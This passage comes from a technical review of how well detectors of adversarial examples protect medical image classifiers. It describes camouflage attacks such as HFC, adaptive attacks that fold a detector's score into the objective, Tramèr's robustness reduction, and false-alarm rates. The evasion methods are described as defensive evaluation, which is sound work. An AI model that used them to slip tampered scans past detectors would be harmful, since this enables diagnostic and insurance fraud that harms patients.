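| SVM | 99.5 → 28.6 | 99.1 → 0.0 | 100 → 16.7 | 100 → 6.9 |
| Neural networks | 100 → 60.0 | 100 → 12.8 | 100 → 31.8 | 100 → 0.7 |
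| Dropout uncertainty | 58.9 → 37.4 | 9.1 → 0.0 | 49.9 → 26.1 | 19.2 → 0.0 |

The camouflaged attack still produced the wrong diagnosis for 99.5% of fundus images and 90.9% of X-rays. On chest X-rays, all six detectors had a TPR@90 below 10%, which is what flagging scans at random would give. On fundus images, LID did best but missed 59% of attacks.

A detector can have a tolerable AUC and still be useless at its threshold. Kernel density had an AUC of 73.1% on X-rays, so attacked images usually scored as more suspicious than clean ones, but only 6.8% of them were flagged. Under PGD with HFC, which is almost the same attack, the AUC was 82.3% and TPR@90 was 50.5%. Many attacked X-rays probably score close to the threshold, where a small shift in scores changes the detection rate a lot. Small differences in AUC also deserve little weight, because Yao and colleagues report 73.1%, 70.8% and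 71.3% in different tables for kernel density against BIM on X-rays.

Dropout uncertainty already failed against BIM without camouflage, so CW is a fairer test. HFC lowered the detector's AUC against CW from 93.0% to 32.8% on fundus images and from 98.3% to 26.2% on X-rays.

On the brain scans, all five detectors tested had an AUC of 100% against ordinary PGD. With HFC, this fell to 61.5% for kernel density, 49.3% for LID and 0% for Mahalanobis distance. Every HFC attack changed the diagnosis. The SVM performed best, with an AUC of 75.5% and a TPR@90 of 51.5%. There were only about 75 test volumes, so the TPR@90 is uncertain by roughly 11 percentage points either way.

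At least one other result must be a mistake. Against MIM with HFC on X-rays, the 2023 article reports an AUC of 8.9% and a TPR@90 of 46.7% for the SVM. If 46.7% of the attacked images score higher than 90% of the clean ones, the AUC must be at least 42%.

When Yao and colleagues tested the detectors layer by layer on fundus images, HFC reduced the AUC in every layer, so reading a different layer would not have solved the problem. The attack also didn't need a precise model of normal features. The average AUC of the six detectors on fundus images stayed between about 50% and 55% when the model used anywhere from 1 to 128 clusters per layer.

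### Scans that look too typical

On X-rays, the Mahalanobis detector's scores separated attacked images from clean ones perfectly, but in the wrong direction. The attacked images scored as less suspicious, which is why the AUC was 0.0%.

An attacked image can be closer to the mean than clean images usually are. If a clean image has 2,048 Gaussian features, each will usually deviate a little from its average, and these deviations add up to a squared Mahalanobis distance that averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. An attacked image with a squared distance of 1,000 is about 16 standard deviations below that average, like a patient whose height, weight, blood pressure and two thousand other measurements are all almost exactly average. HFC produces such images because its penalty keeps rewarding a smaller distance even after the image has become more typical than any real scan.

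A detector could exploit this by flagging scores at both ends of the clean range. To keep false alarms at 10%, it might flag the 5% most unusual clean images and the 5% most typical ones. On the X-rays, this should catch the ordinary BIM attacks at one end and the camouflaged ones at the other. On fundus images, reversing the ranking raises the AUC from 6.4% to 93.6%.

This remedy would be less effective against CW with HFC, for which the Mahalanobis AUC was 33.0% on fundus images and 22.4% on X-rays, or 67.0% and 77.6% after reversal. This is probably because CW's loss keeps its full strength until the wrong class leads by the set margin, whereas BIM's loss weakens as the classifier becomes more certain, so the penalty dominates.

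An attacker who learned of the two-ended rule could also stop reducing the distance once it reached a normal value. The camouflaged images would then be spread among the clean ones, and the AUC would be close to 50%. Carlini and Wagner's kernel density attack already used this kind of stopping rule in 2017.

An AUC near 50% is usually worse for the defender than one near zero, since reversing the ranking gains nothing. But it doesn't prove that clean and attacked images are indistinguishable. If clean images score 4, 5 and 6 and attacked images score 1, 2, 9 and 10, the AUC is 50%, yet two thresholds separate them perfectly. LID's AUC on X-rays was 48.6%, but only 1.8% of attacked images scored above the threshold that 10% of clean images exceed. The attacked images' scores may instead be bunched in the middle of the clean range, in which case flagging extreme scores wouldn't help.

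Yao and colleagues treat a lower AUC as a better attack throughout. This is reasonable while the detector flags only high scores, but it makes the Mahalanobis result look like HFC's greatest success. Except for the neural detector's 31.8% on X-rays, the AUCs of kernel density, LID and the neural detector fall to between 48.6% and 78.3%, and these drops are harder to undo.

### Comparison with earlier attacks

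Yao and colleagues also compared HFC with attacks that match a guide image and attacks that target one detector's score. The published table contains an error. For all five detectors, it lists the same AUCs for fundus images matched to the closest guide as for X-rays matched to a random guide. The two rows' success rates differ (81.5% and 94.8%), so somebody probably copied the AUCs from one row to the other. It isn't clear which row's AUCs are correct.

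The remaining fundus results are usable. All the attacks use BIM at ε = 1/256, and the AUCs and success rates are in percent.

| Measure | HFC | Attack matching a random guide | Attack on kernel density | Attack on LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| AUC, kernel density | 74.2 | 75.1 | 51.6 | 87.6 |
| AUC, Mahalanobis distance | 6.4 | 86.1 | 86.5 | 85.4 |
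| AUC, LID | 78.3 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 93.4 |
| AUC, SVM | 28.6 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 61.2 |
| AUC, neural networks | 60.0 | 93.7 | 95.0 | 96.2 |

HFC shares a formula with the Mahalanobis detector, so its success there is unsurprising. The results against the neural detector are more informative, because HFC doesn't contain that detector's score. Matching a random guide left the neural detector's AUC at 93.7%, but HFC lowered it to 60.0%. HFC seems to do better because it controls many layers, and the neural detector combines a separate network for each layer.

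The attack designed against kernel density lowered that detector's AUC to 51.6%, compared with 74.2% under HFC, but Mahalanobis distance, LID and the neural detector still worked. On X-rays, it also lowered kernel density's AUC further than HFC did, to 58.2% compared with 70.8%. An attacker who knows which detector is in use can therefore weaken it considerably more than HFC does.

The attack on LID is less convincing. LID still detected it with an AUC of 93.4% on fundus images, higher than for any other attack in the table. A detector should not be best at catching the attack designed to evade it, so the optimisation probably worked badly. Carlini and Wagner had a similar problem with dropout uncertainty. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks made with their first combined objective, and they traced this failure to the scale of the numbers in the objective. Yao and colleagues conclude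 that HFC greatly outperforms other adaptive attacks, but for LID the comparison may only show that HFC outperforms a poorly optimised attack.

### When the attacker has to guess the parameters

Yao and colleagues also tested HFC in the semi-white-box setting, computing the attacks on substitute networks. They allowed a budget of 4/256, four times as large as before. The AUCs in the table are again for BIM alone and for BIM with HFC.

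| Classifier and images | Kernel density | Mahalanobis | LID | SVM | Neural networks | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fundus | 98.7 → 78.0 | 100 → 9.1 | 99.5 → 68.0 | 92.1 → 16.9 | 100 → 43.8 | 83.2 → 68.2 |
| ResNet-50, X-ray | 92.6 → 89.4 | 95.4 → 85.9 | 79.5 → 71.5 | 24.1 → 11.4 | 99.5 → 79.5 | 85.8 → 76.4 |
| VGG-16, fundus | 72.3 → 50.9 | 89.6 → 18.2 | 81.5 → 64.6 | 48.1 → 28.8 | 95.2 → 16.7 | 88.6 → 73.2 |
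| VGG-16, X-ray | 46.4 → 34.6 | 89.2 → 8.6 | 81.3 → 49.4 | 73.6 → 41.3 | 98.5 → 69.5 | 98.3 → 88.9 |

Camouflage carried over to the original classifier in most cases, but it reduced the share of wrong diagnoses by about 9 to 15 percentage points. The attacker also had a large advantage, because Yao and colleagues trained the substitute classifiers on the same images as the originals. A dishonest medical practice that submits scans to an insurer would rarely have the developer's training data.

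The detectors held up much better for the ResNet-50 on chest X-rays. Kernel density's AUC fell by only 3.2 percentage points, and the Mahalanobis detector kept an AUC of 85.9% even though the attack used nearly the same formula as the detector. Part of the reason may be that camouflage computed on a substitute model makes that model's features look normal, but not necessarily the original's. This can't be the full explanation, because HFC transferred well to the same architecture on fundus images and to the VGG-16 on the same X-rays. Yao and colleagues don't explain the exception. They also give no TPR@90 for these tests, so we don't know what share of attacks the detectors would catch at a practical threshold.

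Some detectors failed even against attacks that did not use HFC. On X-rays, the SVM's AUC was 24.1% for ordinary BIM attacks transferred to the ResNet-50, and kernel density's was 46.4% for those transferred to the VGG-16. This agrees with Lu, Chen and Yu's earlier finding that LID works poorly when the perturbation comes from another network.

### The same attack on everyday photographs

Yao and colleagues ran HFC on CIFAR-10 to test whether medical images are especially easy to camouflage. They used larger budgets there, because smaller ones changed the class less reliably. The AUCs before and after camouflage, all with a ResNet-50, were:

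| Detector | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/256 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/256 | Chest X-ray, ε = 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 76.4 → 30.1 | 87.5 → 24.0 | 100 → 71.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.4 → 82.7 | 99.0 → 76.4 | 100 → 0.0 |
| LID | 80.8 → 58.7 | 90.3 → 54.1 | 100 → 48.6 |
| SVM | 96.9 → 87.9 | 99.0 → 85.8 | 100 → 16.7 |
| Neural networks | 99.8 → 87.3 | 100 → 80.7 | 100 → 31.8 |

The paper reports larger drops on X-rays than on CIFAR-10, which is true for four of the five detectors. The exception, kernel density, fell by 28.7 percentage points on X-rays but by 46.3 and 63.5 on CIFAR-10. The results for the other four support the view that attacks are easier to camouflage among medical features, although the datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, as they did in the stress test.

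On CIFAR-10, doubling the perturbation budget made ordinary BIM at least as easy to detect with every detector, but made camouflaged BIM harder to detect for detectors that flag high scores. A larger budget also generally helped HFC evade detection on the medical images. A defender therefore can't assume that the strongest perturbations will be the easiest to find.

### Detectors that never saw a camouflaged attack

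Yao and colleagues trained their detectors on ordinary attacks and then tested them on camouflaged ones. Trained detectors such as the SVM and the neural networks handle this mismatch badly, and it also affects the layer weights in the Mahalanobis and LID detectors. An SVM with an AUC of 16.7% still gives camouflaged X-rays systematically different scores from clean ones, so retraining it on HFC examples might restore much of its performance, but Yao and colleagues don't report such a test. Retraining would do little for kernel density, which models normal features from clean images alone.

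The attacker in these experiments hadn't adapted to the detector either. HFC aims for normal features in general and doesn't use any detector's output. The attack on kernel density shows how much an attacker can gain from a more specific target, so the AUCs of 74% and 78% under HFC can't be used to estimate how well the detector would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

HFC requires clean images of the attacker's target class, and Yao and colleagues used the classifier's own training images. Keeping that data private may offer little protection. Carlini and Wagner's attack on a kernel density detector worked just as well when the attacker had only 5% of the handwritten digits, none of which the defender had used. Nobody seems to have repeated that test with HFC and a hospital's private scans.

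The smallest perturbations may also be less able to evade detectors once the image is saved. At ε = 1/256, saving in an ordinary file format rounds each change to at most one intensity level. This might disrupt the carefully balanced features more readily than it corrects the wrong diagnosis. Yao and colleagues don't mention rounding the images before testing the detectors. The limitation they name is that HFC can't simply be added to Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

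All the HFC results here come from Yao and colleagues, and independent replications on medical images are hard to find. Their code and two of their three datasets are public, so other researchers could check the fundus and X-ray results and resolve the errors in the tables.

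## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Most tests of detectors run a fixed list of attacks and report how many the detector catches. They leave out attackers who know the detector's formula and parameters and design attacks to evade it.

Even with a budget of one intensity level, an attacker can lower, keep or raise each of the 150,528 values in a typical input image. Four standard attacks produce only a tiny fraction of the 3^150,528 possible images, and the attacker needs just one that changes the diagnosis and passes the detector. A detector's average performance against well-known attacks therefore doesn't measure its security, which depends on the worst image within the budget.

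### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. One attacker didn't know that a detector existed, and another knew the detector and all its parameters. The third knew the method and how the defender had trained the detector, but had to train a copy on different data.

The fully informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five gave no protection, three slightly increased the perturbation that an attack needed, and two helped only on simple images. Six were much less effective than their developers believed even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because the original tests had used weak attacks. Metzen and colleagues' neural detector caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the CW attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of attacks but flagged 28% of clean images.

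An attacker can target a neural detector by merging it with the classifier. The merged classifier has one extra class, "adversarial", whose score is the highest ordinary class score multiplied by 1 + D, where D is the detector's output and is positive when the detector flags the image. If the diagnoses score 8 and 5 and D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.25, the extra class scores 6 and the diagnosis that scored 8 wins. An ordinary attack that makes a wrong diagnosis win in the merged classifier therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. One detector had caught 98% of CW attacks on handwritten digits. Attacks on the merged classifier evaded it every time, and the average perturbation grew only from 2.05 to 2.31 in Euclidean distance.

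Another detector looked for unusual values in the image's last principal components, which are the patterns that vary least among clean images. It worked on handwritten digits, but only because their border pixels are nearly always zero and standard attacks made them slightly positive. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference in these components between clean and attacked images. Fundus photographs also have a black border, so a detector could do well on them for a similarly superficial reason.

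Dropout uncertainty resisted attack best. An attack that averaged its objective over many random versions of the network fooled the defence 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 it needed a perturbation about five times as large as on an undefended network. People still couldn't see the change. A detector can therefore force an attacker to use a larger perturbation without preventing the attack, and whether this matters depends on how large the perturbation can be before a doctor notices.

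### Why standard attacks stand out

By 2020 nearly all new defences included some kind of adaptive test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one, including several detectors.

One of these detectors, from *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the predicted class's lead over another class shrinks. The table illustrates this with invented scores.

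| Image | Lead | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Smallest successful perturbation | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive attack | 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

PGD maximises the classifier's error, so it gives the wrong class an unusually large lead, much of which disappears when noise is added. The original CW attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, so its images end up right next to the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can change the answer back. Both traits look suspicious, but an attacker can avoid them by aiming for an ordinary lead at an ordinary distance from the boundary.

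Tramèr and colleagues attacked the detector by altering an image to minimise the squared distance between its class scores and those of a real image from another class. The detector's developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, but it caught 17% of these attacks at that budget. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attack also averaged its objective over random noise, the detector caught none, and the attack fooled the classifier every time.

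Matching the class scores may not be enough to evade detection on medical images, where detectors that use internal features also caught CW attacks in which the top class score led by an ordinary margin.

The defenders' own adaptive tests often failed because they optimised the wrong objective. One defence had a separate detector for each class and consulted only the one for the predicted class. Its developers' attack also tried to raise the scores of detectors for the other wrong classes, which wasted part of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time and lowered the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

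Another detector required an image to be stable under noise and also close to the decision boundary in the direction of an attack. Its developers attacked it with a single objective that combined four goals, which is hard to optimise. A simpler attack first made a very confident adversarial example, then used a binary search to move it back towards the original image until it passed both checks. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector didn't flag any of the adversarial examples.

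### A sound test

Testers should state separately what the attacker knows about the classifier and about the detector. Full knowledge of both is the safest assumption, because an attacker can always ignore extra information. Transfer attacks from a substitute model are a poor replacement for attacks that use this knowledge. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so their failure doesn't show that a defence is secure.

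The main result should be the share of attacked images for which the attack both changes the diagnosis and passes the detector. This share can't be calculated from the attack's success rate and the detection rate alone. If an attack changes half the diagnoses and the detector flags half the attacked images, the flagged images could be all the successful attacks or all the failed ones, so the attacker's true success rate could be anything from 0% to 50%.

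The defender also has to set the threshold beforehand, using clean images. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, which is much stricter than TPR@90. If the detector uses randomness, the test should allow repeated submissions. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised classifier that misjudged 5–10% of unaltered images on any given run, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the answer was wrong. LID could have a similar weakness if it uses a new random batch for each scan. If an attacked scan has an independent 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

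Testing several budgets can reveal a weak attack. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best attack cannot become less successful as the budget grows. In Joel and colleagues' MRI tests, the random forest's accuracy against BIM rose from 70.9% to 97.9% when the budget doubled. An attacker with the larger budget could have done better by using the smaller perturbations, so the 97.9% figure doesn't measure the worst case.

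Every detector must fail if the attacker's budget is large enough. If each pixel can change by its full range, the attacker can replace a diseased scan with a real healthy one, which the detector will accept as often as any other healthy scan. An attack that succeeds less often than this at such a budget is badly designed. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) describes a detector, tested on handwritten digits, whose developers reported at most 5% missed attacks with at most 20% false alarms, at a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

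The test should also include attacks with several objectives. A good first objective is to match the features of a real image, and the next should include the detector's own score. Some detectors, such as a random forest or an SVM that takes coded features as input, give the attacker no useful gradient. The attacker can then replace the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation, or estimate the gradient from the detector's outputs.

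Comparing objectives can also reveal mistakes. In one of the thirteen evaluations, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% with the CW loss, although the two success rates normally differ by only a few percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues traced the gap to code that left out the sign step. They also see a warning sign when an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, as happened with Yao and colleagues' attack on LID.

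Finally, the test should report the worst result for each image, because an attacker can try several attacks and submit whichever works. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 scans. The attacker's success rate is 40% if they all succeed on the same scans, but it could reach 100% if they succeed on mostly different ones.

These checks can show that a test is too weak, but passing them doesn't prove that a detector is secure. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any attack, somebody can build an insecure defence that stops it. Automated attack programs don't solve this problem, and many can't be applied directly to detectors. The best available evidence of security is that a simple defence survives serious attacks designed specifically for it, and that more effort stops helping the attacker. For the defence with one detector per class, doubling the number of attack steps and adding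 ten random restarts lowered accuracy by one further percentage point.

### What the medical studies tested

The table applies these requirements to three medical studies described earlier.

| Part of the test | Ma and colleagues | Joel and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | None | None | None for HFC; the score formula for two comparison attacks |
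| Attacked images counted | All those the classifier originally got right | All | Only those with a changed diagnosis |
| False-alarm rate | Not fixed; AUC only | Not fixed; accuracy only | 10% for the main results; AUC only for the comparison attacks |
| Budget for the detection test | Not stated | Several | Several |
| Effect of a larger budget | Not tested | Detection generally improved | HFC generally evaded detection more easily |
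| Objectives | The classifier's output | The classifier's output | The classifier's output, features in many layers, guide images and two detector scores |
| Worst result for each image | No | No | No |

Ma et al. and Joel et al. measured how well detectors recognise familiar attacks, which is not a measure of security. Mohandas and Manwani reported perfect scores against four standard attacks, but they didn't state the size of the attacks, and these scores don't measure security either.

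Yao and colleagues come closest to a sound test. They report both the attack's success rate and TPR@90, so we can calculate how often an attack fools both the classifier and the detector. On fundus images, HFC with BIM changed 99.5% of diagnoses, and LID missed 59.4% of those attacks, so about 59% of attempts fooled both. On chest X-rays, about 89% did. These rates are lower bounds on what an informed attacker could achieve.

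A stronger medical test would include each detector's own score in the attack's objective, as Yao and colleagues did for kernel density and LID, but would measure how often the attack fools both the classifier and the detector at a fixed false-alarm rate. It would also repeat the attack on LID with a better objective.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

An adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the detector is robust. Tramèr shows how to check a claim of robustness without attacking the detector. He proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, although a very slow one. If that classifier would be far more robust than any known classifier, the claim is probably wrong.

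The classifier and detector together form one system that either returns a diagnosis or rejects the image. The system is robust on a clean scan x at distance ε if it diagnoses x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the same diagnosis or rejects the image. A system that rejects every image is not robust, because it has to accept the clean scan.

The new classifier runs the system on a possibly altered scan x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the classifier returns the system's diagnosis. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts and returns the system's diagnosis of that image, or guesses if no such image exists.

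Suppose the system is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the system accepts x̂, its diagnosis is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find at least one accepted image, because the original scan x is itself within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different accepted image x′, but the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

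The system is robust for every image within ε of x, and it accepted x′, so its diagnosis of x′ is correct. The new classifier is therefore correct for every x̂ within ε/2 of x. This holds for each scan on which the original system is robust, so the new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the system's robust accuracy with detection at ε.

A one-pixel image shows why the distance halves. Suppose the original has a brightness of 117 and is diseased, and the system is robust at a distance of 2. It rejects 116, 118 and 119. It accepts 120 as healthy, which is allowed because 120 is three steps from the original. If an attacker submits 118, the classifier searches from 117 to 119, finds 117 and correctly returns "diseased". If the attacker submits 119, which the system would have rejected, the classifier searches from 118 to 120, finds only 120 and wrongly returns "healthy".

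Error-correcting codes have the same property. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search makes the classifier impractical. Even if ε/2 is one intensity level, there are 3^150,528 candidates for a typical input image. A gradient-based search is much faster but may miss an accepted image, because it can get stuck at local optima of the network's scores. An attacker could still use it, because if it finds an accepted image with the wrong diagnosis, and x̂ is within ε/2 of the original, that image is a successful adversarial example within ε.

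Tramèr argues that a slow classifier with unprecedented robustness, though not impossible in principle, would be surprising because nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers much more robust. The main limit on robustness seems to be training data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images and still do much worse on new attacked images. The construction adds no training data, since it only uses the finished system in a different way.

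Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently classified image within ε/2. But the detector's accuracy on clean images can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy, and searching for such images is again slow. So if we ignore computation time, the option to reject images at most doubles the perturbation that a defence can withstand.

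### Twelve implausible claims out of fourteen

Tramèr applied the reduction to 14 published detectors. Most papers didn't report robust accuracy with detection, so he estimated it from three error rates:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate − classifier's error on clean images

The formula may count the same image twice, which makes the estimate cautious. But it treats the published miss rate as the worst case, even if that rate was measured only on standard attacks. The result is therefore what a paper's figures would imply if they measured security against an attacker who knows the detector.

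For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than the best known classifier at half the distance. The table includes three of these 12, all methods that the medical studies also use, and one of the two exceptions.

| Detector | Images | Distance ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best robust classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Handwritten digits | 4.2, Euclidean | at least 99% | 72% |
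| Feinman and colleagues' detector | CIFAR-10 | 2.7, Euclidean | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |

None of the 14 papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. Their tests were most likely too weak, and later attacks did break many of these detectors. The last row shows that the check can miss a bad detector. The claim for *The Odds are Odd* implies nothing extraordinary, yet the adaptive attack described above reduced the detector's detection rate to zero.

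The reduction requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The L∞ and Euclidean norms do, but the usual measure of a sticker or patch, its size, doesn't. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the patched camera lens that Finlayson and colleagues imagined.

### The reduction at medical budgets

The medical claims are for much smaller perturbations. Yao and colleagues report that their neural detector caught every ordinary BIM attack at 1/256, with a 10% false alarm rate. The fundus classifier misclassified 7 of about 733 test images (1%), and the chest X-ray classifier 101 of about 1,173 (8.6%). If BIM were the worst possible attack, the formula would give a robust accuracy with detection of at least 89% on fundus images and 81% on X-rays. The reduction would then give classifiers with the same robust accuracy at 0.5/256.

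Ma and colleagues report only AUCs, which Tramèr excludes because a single AUC normally gives no useful bound, but an AUC very close to 100% does. By the reasoning used earlier for TPR@90, the miss rate at a false-alarm rate f is at most (1 − AUC)/f. Kernel density's AUC of 100.00% on fundus images must be at least 99.995% before rounding, so at 1% false alarms it misses at most 0.5% of these attacks. Since the classifier's error was 9.0%, the implied robust accuracy is at least 89.5%. If the unstated budget was 1/255, this also applies to a classifier at 0.5/255.

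An accuracy of 81% to 89.5% at 0.5/255 doesn't seem implausible when compared with classifiers trained to be robust, which is the proper comparison. Tramèr lists accuracies of 85% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 55% on ImageNet at 1/255. Medical features are easier to move, but the budget here is only a quarter of the one for CIFAR-10, and there are two classes instead of ten. The same accuracy would be a huge improvement for an ordinary medical classifier, since BIM defeated Ma and colleagues' X-ray classifier almost every time at only 0.3/255.

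The implied result is trivial if the attacker has to submit an ordinary file with 256 intensity levels. No pixel in such a file can change by half a level, so the only image within that distance is the original, and any classifier's robust accuracy at this budget equals its ordinary accuracy. The reduction is informative at 1/256 only if pixel values can change by fractions of a level, for example in a CT scan with 4,096 levels or when an attacker alters a photograph after the software has resized it.

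The argument against these detectors at 1/256 therefore depends on camouflaged attacks that actually evade them. The reduction becomes more useful at larger budgets, and Joel and colleagues' results allow a comparison on medical images at ε = 0.008, about two intensity levels. Half their test images were clean, so the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to twice the detector's error. For each kind of scan, the table uses the detector that was most accurate against BIM. The last column gives the accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers, measured on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, so their accuracy on attacked images alone is probably lower.

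| Images | Detector's accuracy at 0.008 | Implied robust accuracy at 0.004 | Adversarial training at 0.004, mixed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 99.3% | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| Mammogram | 100.0% | 76.4% | 66.6% |
| MRI | 97.9% | 88.2% | 87.9% |

The implied accuracy is close to the adversarial training result for CT and MRI, but ten percentage points higher for mammograms. The adversarially trained mammogram classifier was 70.4% accurate on clean images, so it must have been only about 63% accurate on attacked ones, and it might do worse against attacks aimed at it. If the perfect detection of attacked mammograms is taken as a claim about security, it would therefore imply a classifier at least 13 percentage points more robust than the one adversarial training produced on the same scans.

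That makes the mammogram detector the most suspect of the three. The obvious next test is an attack that includes the detector's output in its objective. The detector is a separate neural network, and Carlini and Wagner found that such detectors were the least effective of those they tested.

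## False alarms, unfamiliar scans and rare disease

A detector that catches every attack is still unusable if it flags too many clean scans. TPR@90, the detection rate when 10% of clean images cause false alarms, is a lenient measure for clinical use. At that false alarm rate, a hospital that takes 1,000 scans a day would get about 100 false alarms daily. If a radiologist spent three minutes on each, checking them would take five hours.

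### How many alarms are real

Nobody knows how often attackers tamper with scans. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that they alter one scan in 10,000 and that the detector catches 99% of these attacks. A million scans then include 100 attacks, with these results:

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 99,990 | About 1 in 1,000 |
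| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

A better detection rate would hardly change the last column, because there is only one more attack to catch. The column depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, and the medical test sets are too small for researchers to measure a rate as low as 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector stays below that rate, they would need to test about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm. Yao and colleagues had roughly 220 fundus images for testing, so even with no false alarms they could not have ruled out a rate as high as 1.4%.

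A larger share of alarms are real where attacks are more common. If an insurer audits a practice that alters one scan in 100, about half the alarms from a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate are real. The detector could therefore help investigate a suspect even if it is nearly useless for screening every patient.

Camouflaging an attack can make a detector's alarms misleading. Yao and colleagues used HFC to camouflage PGD attacks on chest X-rays. At a threshold that flagged 10% of clean images, LID flagged only 1.5% of the attacked ones, so a flagged X-ray was less likely to be adversarial than an unflagged one.

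### Clean images missing from the tests

Yao and colleagues excluded clean images that the classifier misdiagnosed from their detector tests. This is reasonable in a study of attacks, since changing an already wrong diagnosis proves little, but a hospital can't discard such scans. The excluded images made up about 1% of the fundus test images, 9% of the chest X-rays and 17% of the brain CT volumes (50 of about 297).

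Classifiers probably make more mistakes on unusual scans, which may also have unusual features. If the detector flagged every misdiagnosed scan, a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% would become 18% on the X-rays and 25% on the brain scans. If it flagged none of them, the rates would be 9% and 8%. Ma and colleagues also left out misdiagnosed images, so their near-perfect AUCs don't cover those images either.

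Some of these extra alarms would still be useful, because a flag on an untampered scan that the classifier misdiagnosed gives a doctor the chance to correct the diagnosis.

A single threshold can also distribute false alarms unfairly. Suppose 95% of patients are healthy and 5% have a certain disease. A detector that flags 8% of the healthy patients and 48% of the ill ones has an overall false-alarm rate of 10%. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, set a separate threshold for each class because scores on slides of mouse liver varied so much between healthy tissue and the known diseases. Even among healthy samples, tissue with little stored glycogen and tissue at the edge of the slice scored as outliers. Separate thresholds would make a tampering detector fairer, but an attacker who chooses the classifier's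 diagnosis would also choose the threshold.

### New scanners and different patients

Tampering is only one of many things that can make a scan's features unusual. Researchers also use Mahalanobis distance to find out-of-distribution scans, meaning scans unlike the classifier's training data. A high AUC is good for that purpose, because the hospital wants to know when a scan is out of distribution, but it also means that a tampering detector using the same distance will raise false alarms on such scans when nobody has tampered with them.

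In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a ResNet-18 to find fluid around the lungs on X-rays without pacemakers or other devices, then tested it on X-rays of patients with pacemakers. They also trained on men and tested on women. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detection methods on tissue slides, surgical video and brain MRI. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) used some of the same slides, but took the features from a general-purpose vision transformer without medical training.

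The table gives the Mahalanobis AUCs in percent. The "flagged" columns estimate how many unfamiliar scans would cause an alarm at a threshold that passes 90% of familiar ones. These estimates are rough because they are based on the assumption that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Change in the scans | Study | AUC, last layer of features | Flagged | AUC, other layers | Flagged |
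|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New slide scanner | Gutbrod and colleagues | 58.6 | 16% | 99.2 (all layers) | 98% |
| Other MRI scanner or type of MRI scan | Gutbrod and colleagues | 96.3 | 89% | 100.0 (all layers) | 100% |
| Smoke during surgery | Gutbrod and colleagues | 56.0 | 14% | 65.1 (all layers) | 23% |
| New slide scanner | Di Salvo and colleagues | 92.6 | 78% | – | – |
| Children instead of adults | Di Salvo and colleagues | 93.1 | 79% | – | – |
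| Pacemakers | Anthony and Kamnitsas | 57.1 | 15% | 75.1 (best layer) | 37% |
| Women instead of men | Anthony and Kamnitsas | 55.6 | 14% | 72.2 (best layer) | 33% |

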